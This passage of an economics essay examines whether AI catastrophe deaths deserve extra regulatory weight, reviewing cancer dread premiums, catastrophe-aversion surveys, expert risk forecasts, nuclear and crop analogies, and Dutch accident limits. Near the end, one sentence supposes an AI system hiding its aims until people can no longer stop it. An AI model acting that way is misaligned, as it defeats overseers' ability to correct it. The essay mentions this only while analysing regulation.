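In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, valued preventing a death at about £1 million, or £2 million if the cause was cancer. *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (McDonald, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1985 British survey as evidence for a premium of that size. Respondents would pay almost twice as much to reduce cancer deaths as to reduce road deaths by the same number. HSE said it planned research to check whether the doubling was right. The European Commission also recommended a cancer premium in 2001, of 50%.

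UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views for pipeline operators, too doubles the value of preventing a death if the cause is cancer, from a base of £1.25 million. It also describes another way British regulation favors safety. A company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so it may have to spend more than the benefit is worth. If officials set the limit at twice the benefit, a company would have to spend up to £5 million to prevent one cancer death, half of it because of the cancer premium.

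HSE's current list, *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, puts the human cost of a fatal injury at £1,694,000. It has no separate value for cancer deaths, though HSE tells analysts to consider whether a case needs an adjusted figure.

### Dread of cancer or dislike of illness

HSE later paid McDonald and colleagues to study the cancer premium. In January 2012 they interviewed 157 Newcastle residents aged 30 to 50, using a method called a risk-risk trade-off. It avoids asking people to put a price on tiny risks, which they do badly.

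Participants imagined that the government was cutting its safety budget, so that either their risk of dying on the road or their risk of dying of cancer had to rise. Both risks started at 1,000 in 60 million, roughly the British risk of dying in a road accident. At first the choice was between equal increases of 50 in 60 million. The researchers then made the increase in the less feared risk larger, step by step, until the participant switched. Suppose a woman would accept up to 100 in 60 million of extra road risk to avoid 50 in 60 million of extra cancer risk. To her, a cancer death is twice as bad as a road death:

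value of avoiding cancer ÷ value of avoiding a road death = 100 ÷ 50 = 2

The researchers varied when each death would happen and how long the person would be ill. In every row of the table but the last, the cancer death followed a year of illness and the road death came within minutes or hours.

| Cancer death compared with road death | Average ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both in 2 years | 9.3 | 4.8 to 18.2 |
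| Both in 10 years | 9.8 | 4.9 to 19.7 |
| Cancer in 10 years, road in 2 years | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Cancer in 25 years, road in 2 years | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Both in 10 years, after 1–2 weeks of illness | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

The last row is the most informative about dread. When the two deaths came at the same time and after the same short illness, people did not mind dying of cancer more than dying in a road accident. In a further analysis of all the answers, each extra month of illness raised the relative value of avoiding the death by 13% to 14%. Apparent dread of cancer may therefore be mostly a dislike of long illness.

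Delay works in the other direction, because people care less about a death that is further off. McDonald and colleagues expressed the two effects in one formula:

cancer value ÷ road value = (1 + x) ÷ (1 + r)^(years of delay)

Here x is the premium for cancer, including the year of illness, and r is the rate at which people discount the future. From the third and fourth rows of the table, they calculated that r is 7.4% a year and that cancer is 1.43 times as bad as a road death at the same date. They concluded that a delay of ten years or more cancels the premium, though by their formula five years would be enough. They also concluded that their sample gave no support to HSE's doubling. Cancers caused by exposure at work typically take 5 to 25 years to appear.

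The 1.43 figure is less reliable than it looks. The formula implies that people who compare deaths at the same date should also rate cancer 1.43 times as bad, but when the researchers asked them directly, the average was more than nine. Some answers were so extreme that the researchers dropped them. A few participants would have accepted a risk of 50 million in 60 million, or five chances in six, of dying one way to avoid a tiny increase in the risk of dying the other way. An agency could derive a premium of 43% or more than 800% from the same group, depending on which answers it used.

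Either way, little of this premium would carry over to an AI disaster. An engineered virus would probably kill most of its victims within weeks, and a power grid failure might kill people without making them ill first. If victims would suffer for longer, analysts can add the cost of the illness separately, without counting dread.

People's own exposure matters too. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Dread risks*, aimed to estimate how the VSL for a cause of death depends on both people's dread of it and their own risk of dying from it. A low personal risk can offset dread, so someone horrified by the thought of burning to death in a train may still care more about road safety because she drives every day and seldom travels by train. McDonald and colleagues used similar materials and found in early trials that differences in people's starting risks overwhelmed any effect of dread,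 so they told everyone that the two risks being compared were equal.

AI catastrophe may be like the train fire. Far more Americans see AI as very risky for society than for themselves, so some people who dread a catastrophe may still pay little to avoid dying in it.

McDonald and colleagues reviewed other cancer studies, whose results vary widely. In one, Americans valued avoiding cancer three times as much as avoiding a road death when the cancer would take five years to appear, but only 1.5 times as much when it would take 25. Two other American studies found no significant difference. Italians valued it almost twice as much and Czechs two and a half times as much, but the researchers had told them little about the disease, so participants had to imagine the symptoms. Canadians valued avoiding cancer less than avoiding illness from microbes in drinking water.

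More recent European studies give some support to a premium. In Czech surveys described by ECHA, the EU chemicals agency, greater dread of cancer was associated with a higher VSL. *Dread and Risk Elimination Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life* (Olofsson, Gerdtham and colleagues, 2019) compared cancer with road accidents, cardiac arrest and the nerve disease ALS in a survey of 500 Swedes, and later reviewers count its results in favor of a premium. Reviewers for the UK government caution that extremely wide confidence intervals can make such comparisons hard to interpret.

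### The newest review

In October 2025 the OECD presented an analysis of studies that estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL). EAERE's *Evaluating the economic benefits of environmental policies that save lives* (2025) calls it the largest ever attempted. The OECD's researchers combined thousands of estimates from around the world and looked for factors that reliably raised or lowered the VSL.

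The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* compares causes of death using up to 2,448 estimates from recent studies, with deaths at work as the baseline. Studies about cancer gave a VSL $1.6 million to $2.1 million higher. That difference is about a fifth to a quarter of the $8.5 million VSL the OECD recommends for the United States, and about half the 50% premium that the hypothetical AI rule needs to break even.

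The categories closest to an AI catastrophe are human-caused disasters, such as nuclear accidents, and contagious diseases. Neither had a statistically significant effect on the VSL. For human-caused disasters, the estimated effect ranged from an increase of $2.0 million to a reduction of $1.9 million, depending on what else the researchers took into account. Even in the version with the highest estimate, the confidence interval ran from a reduction of $4.5 million to an increase of $8.6 million. That range includes both no premium and a 50% premium on a VSL of $10 million. The estimates for contagious disease were lower than for deaths at work, but not significantly.

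Terrorism would be another useful comparison, because attackers kill deliberately and often kill many people at once, but the OECD analysis has no separate category for it. The nearest category may be crime, which had no significant effect. Studies of military risks gave lower values than studies of ordinary jobs in two of the four versions, but soldiers may tolerate risk better than other people, so the military results are weak evidence of what civilians would pay to avoid an attack.

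Fear after an event can temporarily raise the VSL. The OECD researchers cite a study from Taiwan during the 2003 SARS epidemic that found much higher values than usual and attributed them to public concern at the time. But the OECD found no such effect in studies conducted during Covid-19. The researchers accept that dread and the catastrophic nature of a pandemic might raise the VSL, but think there is too little evidence to say by how much.

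The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises adjusting the VSL for income but not for the type of risk. It found a cancer premium but considers it hard to apply because cancers differ so much. If a premium for cancer, the most studied dreaded cause of death, is too uncertain to use, a regulator would need much better evidence before adding one for AI.

### One large accident or many small ones

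Surveys have mostly not supported the idea that people find mass deaths worse. Rheinberger and Treich gathered 19 sets of results, mostly from surveys that asked people to act as a planner choosing between risks to others. People were catastrophe-accepting in 13 sets and catastrophe-averse in three, and the results were mixed in the other three.

In 1984 Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the number of accidents that kill one person or the number that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the 300-death accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

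Transport planners face the same question, because money spent on preventing train crashes could often go to preventing individual falls and collisions. In a study published in 1995, 222 people considered whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate ones were. When they had to spend a safety budget on preventing either large or small accidents, 23% chose the large ones.

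Rheinberger used people's choices between road safety policies to estimate the exponent in the formula for weighting large losses. He got 0.84, which makes an accident that kills ten people about as bad as seven separate deaths.

The main contrary result comes from Itaoka and colleagues (2006), who studied what people would pay to reduce deaths from fossil fuel and nuclear power. They described possible nuclear accidents by their probability and death toll, which was in the thousands. People were catastrophe-averse, because they responded to the number who would die if an accident happened and not to its probability. This could reflect a considered view that nuclear disasters are especially bad, but people would also answer this way if fear made them ignore the odds, and their choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

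Rheinberger and Treich suggest that the road and nuclear results differ because of dread and control. Drivers feel that they control much of their own risk, whereas people living near a reactor can do little about theirs. The accidents also differed in size, with at most six deaths a year on the road and thousands from a reactor. But size alone probably does not explain the contrast, because people in another study were catastrophe-accepting with 5,000 to 20,000 deaths at stake.

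Officials may be more averse to catastrophe than the public. In a 2012 Swedish study of traffic safety, ordinary people preferred preventing frequent accidents that killed one person to preventing rare ones that killed many. About 40% of public administrators took each side, and the rest were indifferent. In a French study, 22 senior officials responsible for local safety were strongly catastrophe-averse, perhaps because they were thinking about the blame that follows a disaster or their capacity to respond to one. An agency that adds weight for catastrophe may therefore be following its own staff's preferences rather than the public's.

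### Why people might prefer deaths to come together

One explanation is psychic numbing, the tendency to feel each further death less as the total rises. Losing 1,000 people may therefore feel less than ten times as bad as losing 100. Rheinberger's exponent of 0.84 fits this, since it would make the larger loss about seven times as bad. If numbing is the cause, though, regulators have a good reason not to copy the public, because people can fail to feel the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 deaths without believing that the second thousand matter less. Sunstein treats ignoring probabilities as an error, and consistency requires treating numbing as one too.

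Whether people seem averse to catastrophe also depends on how researchers describe the choice. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The expected number of deaths was 400 in both cases, but only the second program risked all 600 dying. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain program. When they described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Twenty years later, James Druckman gave people both descriptions at once, and they split almost evenly, with 43% choosing the certain program.

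People also dislike exposing some people to more risk than others. L. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people to imagine 100 islanders who had been exposed to a fatal disease, with too little serum to protect them all fully. Giving everyone the same dose would leave each islander with a 10% risk of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would cut their risk to 5% but leave the 50 southerners with a 15% risk. Ten people would be expected to die under either plan, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

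Rheinberger and Treich count the preference for equal doses as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses make the death toll slightly more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference nobody could be expected to notice. Keller and Sarin also asked which plan was fairer, and the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people want to share risk equally, but poor evidence about whether they mind many deaths happening at once.

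In an earlier study by Max Hammerton and colleagues, however, 100 of 118 people said they would sacrifice one unnamed person to save 99 others rather than expose all 100 to a 1% risk each. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred the shared risk. People's dislike of dooming someone evidently doesn't always determine their choice.

Blame may also matter. After choosing between road policies, Rheinberger's participants said that a planner should be held responsible for many small accidents but tended to see a rare large one as bad luck. That distinction makes some sense for a freak motorway pile-up, but it would be much harder to defend after an AI disaster if investigators found that a company had skipped a safety test.

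### From road accidents to human extinction

Most of these studies concern events with fewer than 1,000 deaths. Only a few reach the 10,000 deaths of the hypothetical AI disaster, and their results conflict. Sunstein's 2007 work used the largest numbers, up to 200 million deaths, and also found catastrophe acceptance. None of the studies covered extinction.

Extending the results to AI is therefore mostly guesswork. With an exponent of 0.84, a disaster that killed 10,000 people would count as much as about 2,300 deaths in separate accidents. But the exponent was estimated from accidents that killed a handful of people, and this disaster would be more than a thousand times larger. Hospitals and courts might stop working. Participants were also told to consider only the deaths, so their answers leave out such costs, which are the most concrete reason for treating large disasters as worse.

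The explanations for catastrophe acceptance apply unevenly to extinction. Numbing might be stronger, because eight billion deaths are harder to imagine than 300. Concern about dooming particular people would disappear, since everyone would die. Some people would care about the loss of future generations, which a survey about train crashes can't measure.

AI also differs from most of the hazards in these studies because nobody knows the odds. Rheinberger and Treich point to experiments in which people facing unlikely losses preferred an option with unknown odds to one with known odds. They consider it unclear whether people would take this attitude toward environmental catastrophes or focus on the worst case, as supporters of precaution do, and AI is at least as unfamiliar.

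The nuclear study is probably the closest match, because AI is more like nuclear power than driving in how little control individuals have over it. That makes catastrophe aversion about AI plausible, but a regulator who used this comparison would be relying mainly on one study. Attitudes can also change quickly after an accident. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, people living near a nuclear plant in China judged the risk of an accident to be much higher and much less acceptable than before. A survey about AI might likewise find far more aversion just after a serious incident than just before it.

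### What people would pay to prevent an AI catastrophe

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published survey of how much people would pay to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The closest figure, Jones's $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death, is calculated from the ordinary VSL. That calculation values avoiding an AI death the same as avoiding any other death, so it can't be evidence for or against a dread premium.

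The Newcastle method could supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers could tell participants that their personal risks of dying in an AI disaster and in a road accident were equal, then ask how much extra road risk they would accept to avoid extra AI risk. Changing one detail at a time would separate the possible reasons for their answers. If participants minded the AI risk more even when both kinds of death were sudden and happened one at a time, that would be a dread premium. If they minded it more only when 10,000 people died together, that would be catastrophe aversion. Repeating the questions with a risk ten times larger would show whether participants were paying attention to the odds.

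Researchers would need different questions to study extinction, because it involves more than each participant's own death. They might ask people to compare a disaster that killed everyone with one that left enough survivors to rebuild, with the participant's own chance of dying the same in both. Any extra money people would pay to avoid the first disaster would then reflect concern for other people, society or future generations. Participants might still answer hastily, as the Germans who rated the end of humanity less bad than surveillance probably did.

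An individual's payment also depends on whether other people will contribute. In a 2008 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, groups of six people received €40 each and could give some of it to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose all their remaining money. If everyone gave €2 a round, each player would keep €20 for certain, while if everyone gave nothing, each would keep €4 on average. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. In later versions, groups did much better when they could talk to one another.

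Those players had strong reason to prevent the disaster, but some evidently did not trust the others to help. A survey that asked people what they would give to an AI safety fund could likewise record low amounts from people who cared a great deal, because they doubted that others would give. Asking whether they would vote for a tax that everyone had to pay would avoid this problem.

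## Does public dread track danger and improve regulation?

Asking people what they would pay to avoid a danger shows how much they mind it, but not how dangerous it is. A regulator who listens to them may catch a risk that experts have missed if people mostly dread real dangers, but will spend money where it saves few lives if they often dread the wrong things. Anyone can compare public fear of car crashes or cancer with the number of deaths. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the closest check on public dread of one is what people who work on AI believe.

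### What worries AI researchers

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers the team sorted mentioned existential risk, and 4.0% mentioned keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and lost jobs in 7.1%, and hype also came up more often than existential risk.

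But a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a near certainty of more misinformation could reasonably name misinformation as their greatest worry. Some answers about malicious use may also have referred to mass killing, since few researchers described the misuse they had in mind.

Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. Only about one in seven of those invited answered, and researchers who found the questions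 sensible were probably more likely to do so.

Open questions have the opposite weakness. People answer them with whatever comes to mind first, and Sunstein thinks the public misjudges risk in the same way.

Either way, the researchers' worries look a lot like the public's. Germans and Americans also worried more about surveillance, biased decisions and jobs than about the end of humanity. The two groups want similar things from governments, too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favor slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government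 to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI research done by AI itself. A regulator who heeded the public's wish for a slower pace would therefore be acting in line with many experts' views.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The highest estimates from a large group come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI using the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. They gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, a 21.5% chance. Assuming practical safeguards were in place,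 they still put five risks above 10%.

"Catastrophe" here covers more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or damage to something like democracy on the scale of a whole civilization. At $10 million a death, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the million-death threshold. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have had different thresholds in mind.

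The numbers also become implausible when put together. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

The risks overlap, since a pathogen designed with AI could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon, so the experts' estimates do not imply anything that high. Another panel was much calmer, even though its threshold was easier to reach and its period was about five times as long. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median AI expert saw a 62% chance that AI would, by the end of 2050, cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Part of the gap may come from slow harms on the Delphi list, such as unemployment, which could do enormous damage without any single event.

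The same panel included members of the public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters put the chance of such an event at 70%, and the public put it at 35%. If the experts are right, people expect too few serious AI accidents. Yet in Germany, the public gave a higher probability than the experts did to humans losing control of AI. So people may underestimate the risk of a cyberattack on a power grid and overestimate the risk of an AI takeover, and an agency can't correct both errors with a single premium on AI deaths.

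The panel's experts gave lower odds for much larger disasters. They put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid.

Some people inside the AI companies think the danger is much greater and closer. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that its technology could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post in which he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe. But he called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s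 human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thought 10% "a not unreasonable estimate". The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | None given | 5% |
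| Median expert, slow progress (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) | More than 10% of people die | By 2100 | 2% |
| Median expert, rapid progress (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) | More than 10% of people die | By 2100 | 10% |
| Average expert, dangerous capabilities (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost, or similar | By late 2030 | 21.5% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
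| Irving | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Williams (reported) | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70% |

These figures describe different events over different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Hubinger still disagrees with the calmer panel. His probability that everyone dies within ten years is at least as high as the panel's median estimate, assuming rapid progress, that a tenth of humanity dies by the end of the century.

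Insiders like Hubinger have seen models that outsiders haven't, but they may have taken up safety research because AI already frightened them. Critics quoted by Axios think AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favor them, though that doesn't easily explain a resignation in protest. The Axios journalists take the warnings seriously but call them "impossible to validate or appraise". A regulator can't test public dread against expert opinion when the experts' estimates range from 2% to 70%.

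### Forecasters who expected too little

One way to choose among experts is to see whose predictions have come true. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

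Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, made the same mistake. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that a survey's median forecast for FrontierMath that year was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, but its median forecast for a test of computer hacking was 20 points too low.

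This matters for danger because the calmer panel gave much higher odds of catastrophe if progress was rapid. Take an expert who thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress and a 70% chance of slow progress, and who accepts the panel's figures for each. Her overall estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

If Todd's evidence persuades her to raise the chance of rapid progress to 80%, her estimate goes up to 8.4%, without any change in how dangerous she thinks a powerful AI would be.

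Todd's scoring can't help with that last belief, because he scored test results, company revenue and how much people use AI at work, none of which measures harm. Company leaders have been the best guides to how quickly AI improves, but that doesn't make them good judges of what a very capable system would do. Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on the economy or employment by now. So far, people have predicted what AI can do less accurately than its effects on the world, and the chance of a catastrophe depends on both.

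### An hour at Harvard

If experts can't settle how dangerous AI is, it helps to know what makes ordinary people more or less afraid of it. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that models trained on human writing will be better at understanding human values. The rest of the event was audience questions.

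*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that asked the audience for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if nobody stood in the companies' way. Among the 89 people whose answers before and after the event could be matched, the median rose from 50% to 70%. Most people didn't change their answer, but they chose among seven ranges, such as 40% to 60%, so a few people moving up one range was enough to shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

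The people who knew least moved most:

| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers also became more confident in their answers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. Persuasion could also explain it, because people who hear a good speaker on an unfamiliar subject usually feel surer afterward, whether or not the speaker is right. The drop among the experts comes from two people out of ten, too few to mean much.

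The audience was far from typical, since people who spend an evening on a book with that title mostly already worry about the subject. Their starting median was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023. Only about half of the 180 people in the room answered both surveys, and some of them may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two men reporting the results. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so the effect might have faded by then.

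The result for newcomers is the most relevant to a regulator, because most voters are new to this argument. If an hour of discussion raises their estimates by around 10 points, public estimates of AI risk will partly reflect who has been talking to the public lately. Many more people came across the argument in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The new estimates weren't necessarily worse than the old ones, since a person who had never thought about the risk before the event had no particular reason for her first answer.

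### Nuclear power with its name removed

Nuclear power has been around long enough for researchers to compare people's fear of it with the harm it has done. Dove and Clark's *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use* describes an experiment in which Ahmed Abdulla of the University of California San Diego and Parth Vaishnav of Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how much of the opposition comes from dread. More than 1,200 Americans each put together a mix of energy sources that would cut the country's carbon dioxide emissions. Half saw the sources' names, such as solar, natural gas and nuclear, and the other half saw only each source's environmental and accident risks. Everyone learned how many people had died in the worst accident involving each source.

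In a study by Abdulla and Vaishnav, participants who saw the word "nuclear" consistently chose less of it than those who saw the same statistics without the word. Abdulla and Vaishnav estimate that dread leads people to choose 40% less nuclear generation for 2050 than they otherwise would. They conclude that making reactors safer, and telling the public about it, won't be enough to change people's minds. Kahan reached a similar conclusion about nanotechnology, finding that feelings mattered more among people who knew more about it.

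The experiment shows that people react to the name as well as the numbers, but its design can't show that dread explains the whole difference. "Nuclear" also brings to mind waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, weapons, and companies that people don't trust, none of which appear in accident statistics. Someone who picked less nuclear power because of the waste was not making a mistake about deaths. Separating such objections from fear would have required a version that also told participants about the waste, still without the name.

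The number of deaths caused by fear of nuclear power depends on what people use instead. If a country fills the missing 40% with wind and solar power, few people die as a result. If it burns coal, the air pollution kills many. In *Recalibrating nuclear risk*, John Lindberg of the World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, argues that governments in effect favored fossil fuels over nuclear power and that this caused "many millions of premature deaths", but he cites no study for the number. Coal is much deadlier than nuclear power per unit of electricity, so favoring it would have caused extra deaths. How many depends on how many reactors governments would have built without that fear, and reactors are also expensive and slow to build.

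Reactors have killed few people partly because regulators, responding in part to public fear, made them very safe. We can't tell from the accident record of a strictly regulated industry how many people a loosely regulated one would have killed. Defenders of dread could fairly give it some of the credit for the low death toll, but their argument would justify any amount of regulation unless we also ask how much the last few rules added to safety.

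Lindberg describes another problem that an AI regulator might face. Strict rules on radiation lead people to think it is uniquely dangerous, and their fear then makes the rules hard to relax. In the 1980s and early 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to classify some slightly radioactive materials as "Below Regulatory Concern", but public outrage forced it to withdraw the policy. If an agency gave AI deaths extra weight because people dreaded them, the stricter rules that followed might produce more dread, and the next analyst would find evidence for giving AI deaths even more weight.

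### Modified crops

Genetic technology frightened people less than nuclear power did but seemed more mysterious to them, so it is a test of whether regulators should act on unfamiliarity alone. Farmers have grown genetically modified crops on a large scale since the 1990s, and the health disaster some people feared hasn't happened. Strict rules on these crops therefore seem to have prevented little illness, although nobody can observe what looser testing would have let through. Sunstein had good reason to call genetically modified crops an outdated example of a case for maximin.

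The harm fell mostly on people who never got the crops. The best-known case is Golden Rice, engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind and kill young children. Scientists announced the rice in 2000, but the Philippines did not approve it for commercial growing until 2021, and a court there revoked the approval in 2024. Opposition to genetic modification explains only part of the delay. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to do much good, and breeders then had to get the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to plant. A fair estimate of the harm done by fear would exclude the years spent on this work.

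The precaution did help, since years of testing made an unfamiliar technology fairly well understood. This supports testing periods that end when the evidence is in. Few people who feared the crops changed their minds when that evidence arrived, so officials who waited for the public to feel comfortable would have waited much too long.

### Dangers that people did not dread

Dread looks costly when judged by nuclear power and modified crops, but those examples were chosen because people feared them. The harm from too little fear is easier to miss. Indoor radon, for example, worried the EPA's experts far more than the public and has drawn little protest.

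Pandemics before 2020 are a far more costly example. By the figures that Shulman and Thornley use, pandemics as bad as Covid-19 cost the United States an average of about $160 billion a year. That average was as high in 2015, when almost nobody was thinking about pandemics, as in 2020. For decades, governments mostly didn't buy measures that would have paid for themselves.

More public dread of pandemics might have improved preparation if it had lasted. But fear like Taiwan's during the SARS epidemic tends to rise with an outbreak, when it is too late to build vaccine factories, and fade when the outbreak ends. A regulator guided by that fear would spend heavily in the wrong years. The expected cost of the next pandemic, which can be calculated without anyone being afraid, gave a steadier reason to prepare.

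Zeckhauser and Sunstein picked cases that looked like overreactions, and the pandemic example is selective too, because pandemics were a neglected danger that later occurred. Many other dangers that people neglected in 2015 have still not happened, and some may be as unlikely as everyone assumed. Past neglect therefore does not prove that AI deserves more fear than it gets.

### What accident records can't settle for AI

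Nuclear power has enough reactors that researchers could eventually judge whether people feared it too much. Suppose 400 reactors run for ten years, or 4,000 reactor-years. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident per year, the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 67%. Ten years without a serious accident would therefore be strong evidence for the lower risk.

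We have only one world to observe, and ten years without an AI catastrophe would do little to show whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.1%. The chance of ten such years is 90% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower, so someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would still give the higher one a 48% chance. No one could ever confirm a high estimate of extinction risk from the record, because no one would survive an extinction to examine it. People who think the public is too frightened and people who think it is too calm can therefore keep disagreeing for decades.

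The same problem affects Abdulla and Vaishnav's method. Researchers could describe a hazard with and without the words "artificial intelligence" and see how much the label changes people's choices. That would work for hazards like medical errors, where a hospital can count the mistakes that doctors and software make, but not for loss of control, because researchers would have to give participants a risk estimate and the experts' estimates are disputed.

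Smaller AI disasters will provide some evidence. The panel that gave a 62% chance of an event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to happen by 2035, so within about ten years people will be able to see whose forecasts were closer. Such events would show how well companies and governments contain accidents, and how often AI fails in ways its developers did not expect. They would be a good guide to larger disasters of the same kind, such as power grid or hospital failures, but would reveal much less about a system that hid its aims until people could no longer stop it, because that danger might come without smaller accidents first.

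## What extra weight would change in AI rules

Officials who license chemical plants and nuclear reactors have long had to make decisions about disasters that have never happened. Some gave large death tolls extra weight, usually by limiting how often an accident of a given size may happen. These limits are the closest regulation has come to applying catastrophe aversion, and an AI regulator could copy them.

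### Limits on accidents that kill many people

The Dutch limits are especially strict. South Holland, which includes the port of Rotterdam, states them in Gedeputeerde staten van Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), which has guided its permits for sites with dangerous substances since January 2024. The table shows the yearly chance the province uses as a reference for each size of accident. The last column multiplies that chance by the number of deaths.

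| Deaths among people nearby | Reference chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

An accident ten times larger has to be a hundred times rarer, so the expected number of deaths the province tolerates falls tenfold at each step. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of a university textbook, writes this kind of limit as

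highest chance of N or more deaths = C ÷ N^a

In the Dutch limit, C is 0.001 and a is 2, so an accident ten times larger must be a hundred times rarer. If a were 1, it would only have to be ten times rarer, and the limit would treat deaths in one large accident the same as deaths spread across many small ones. The exponent a works much like g in the formula that weights deaths, so the Dutch limit reflects far more aversion to catastrophe than the g of 1.2 used earlier. The Danish EPA (2009) found that other European regulators were converging on the same hundredfold rule.

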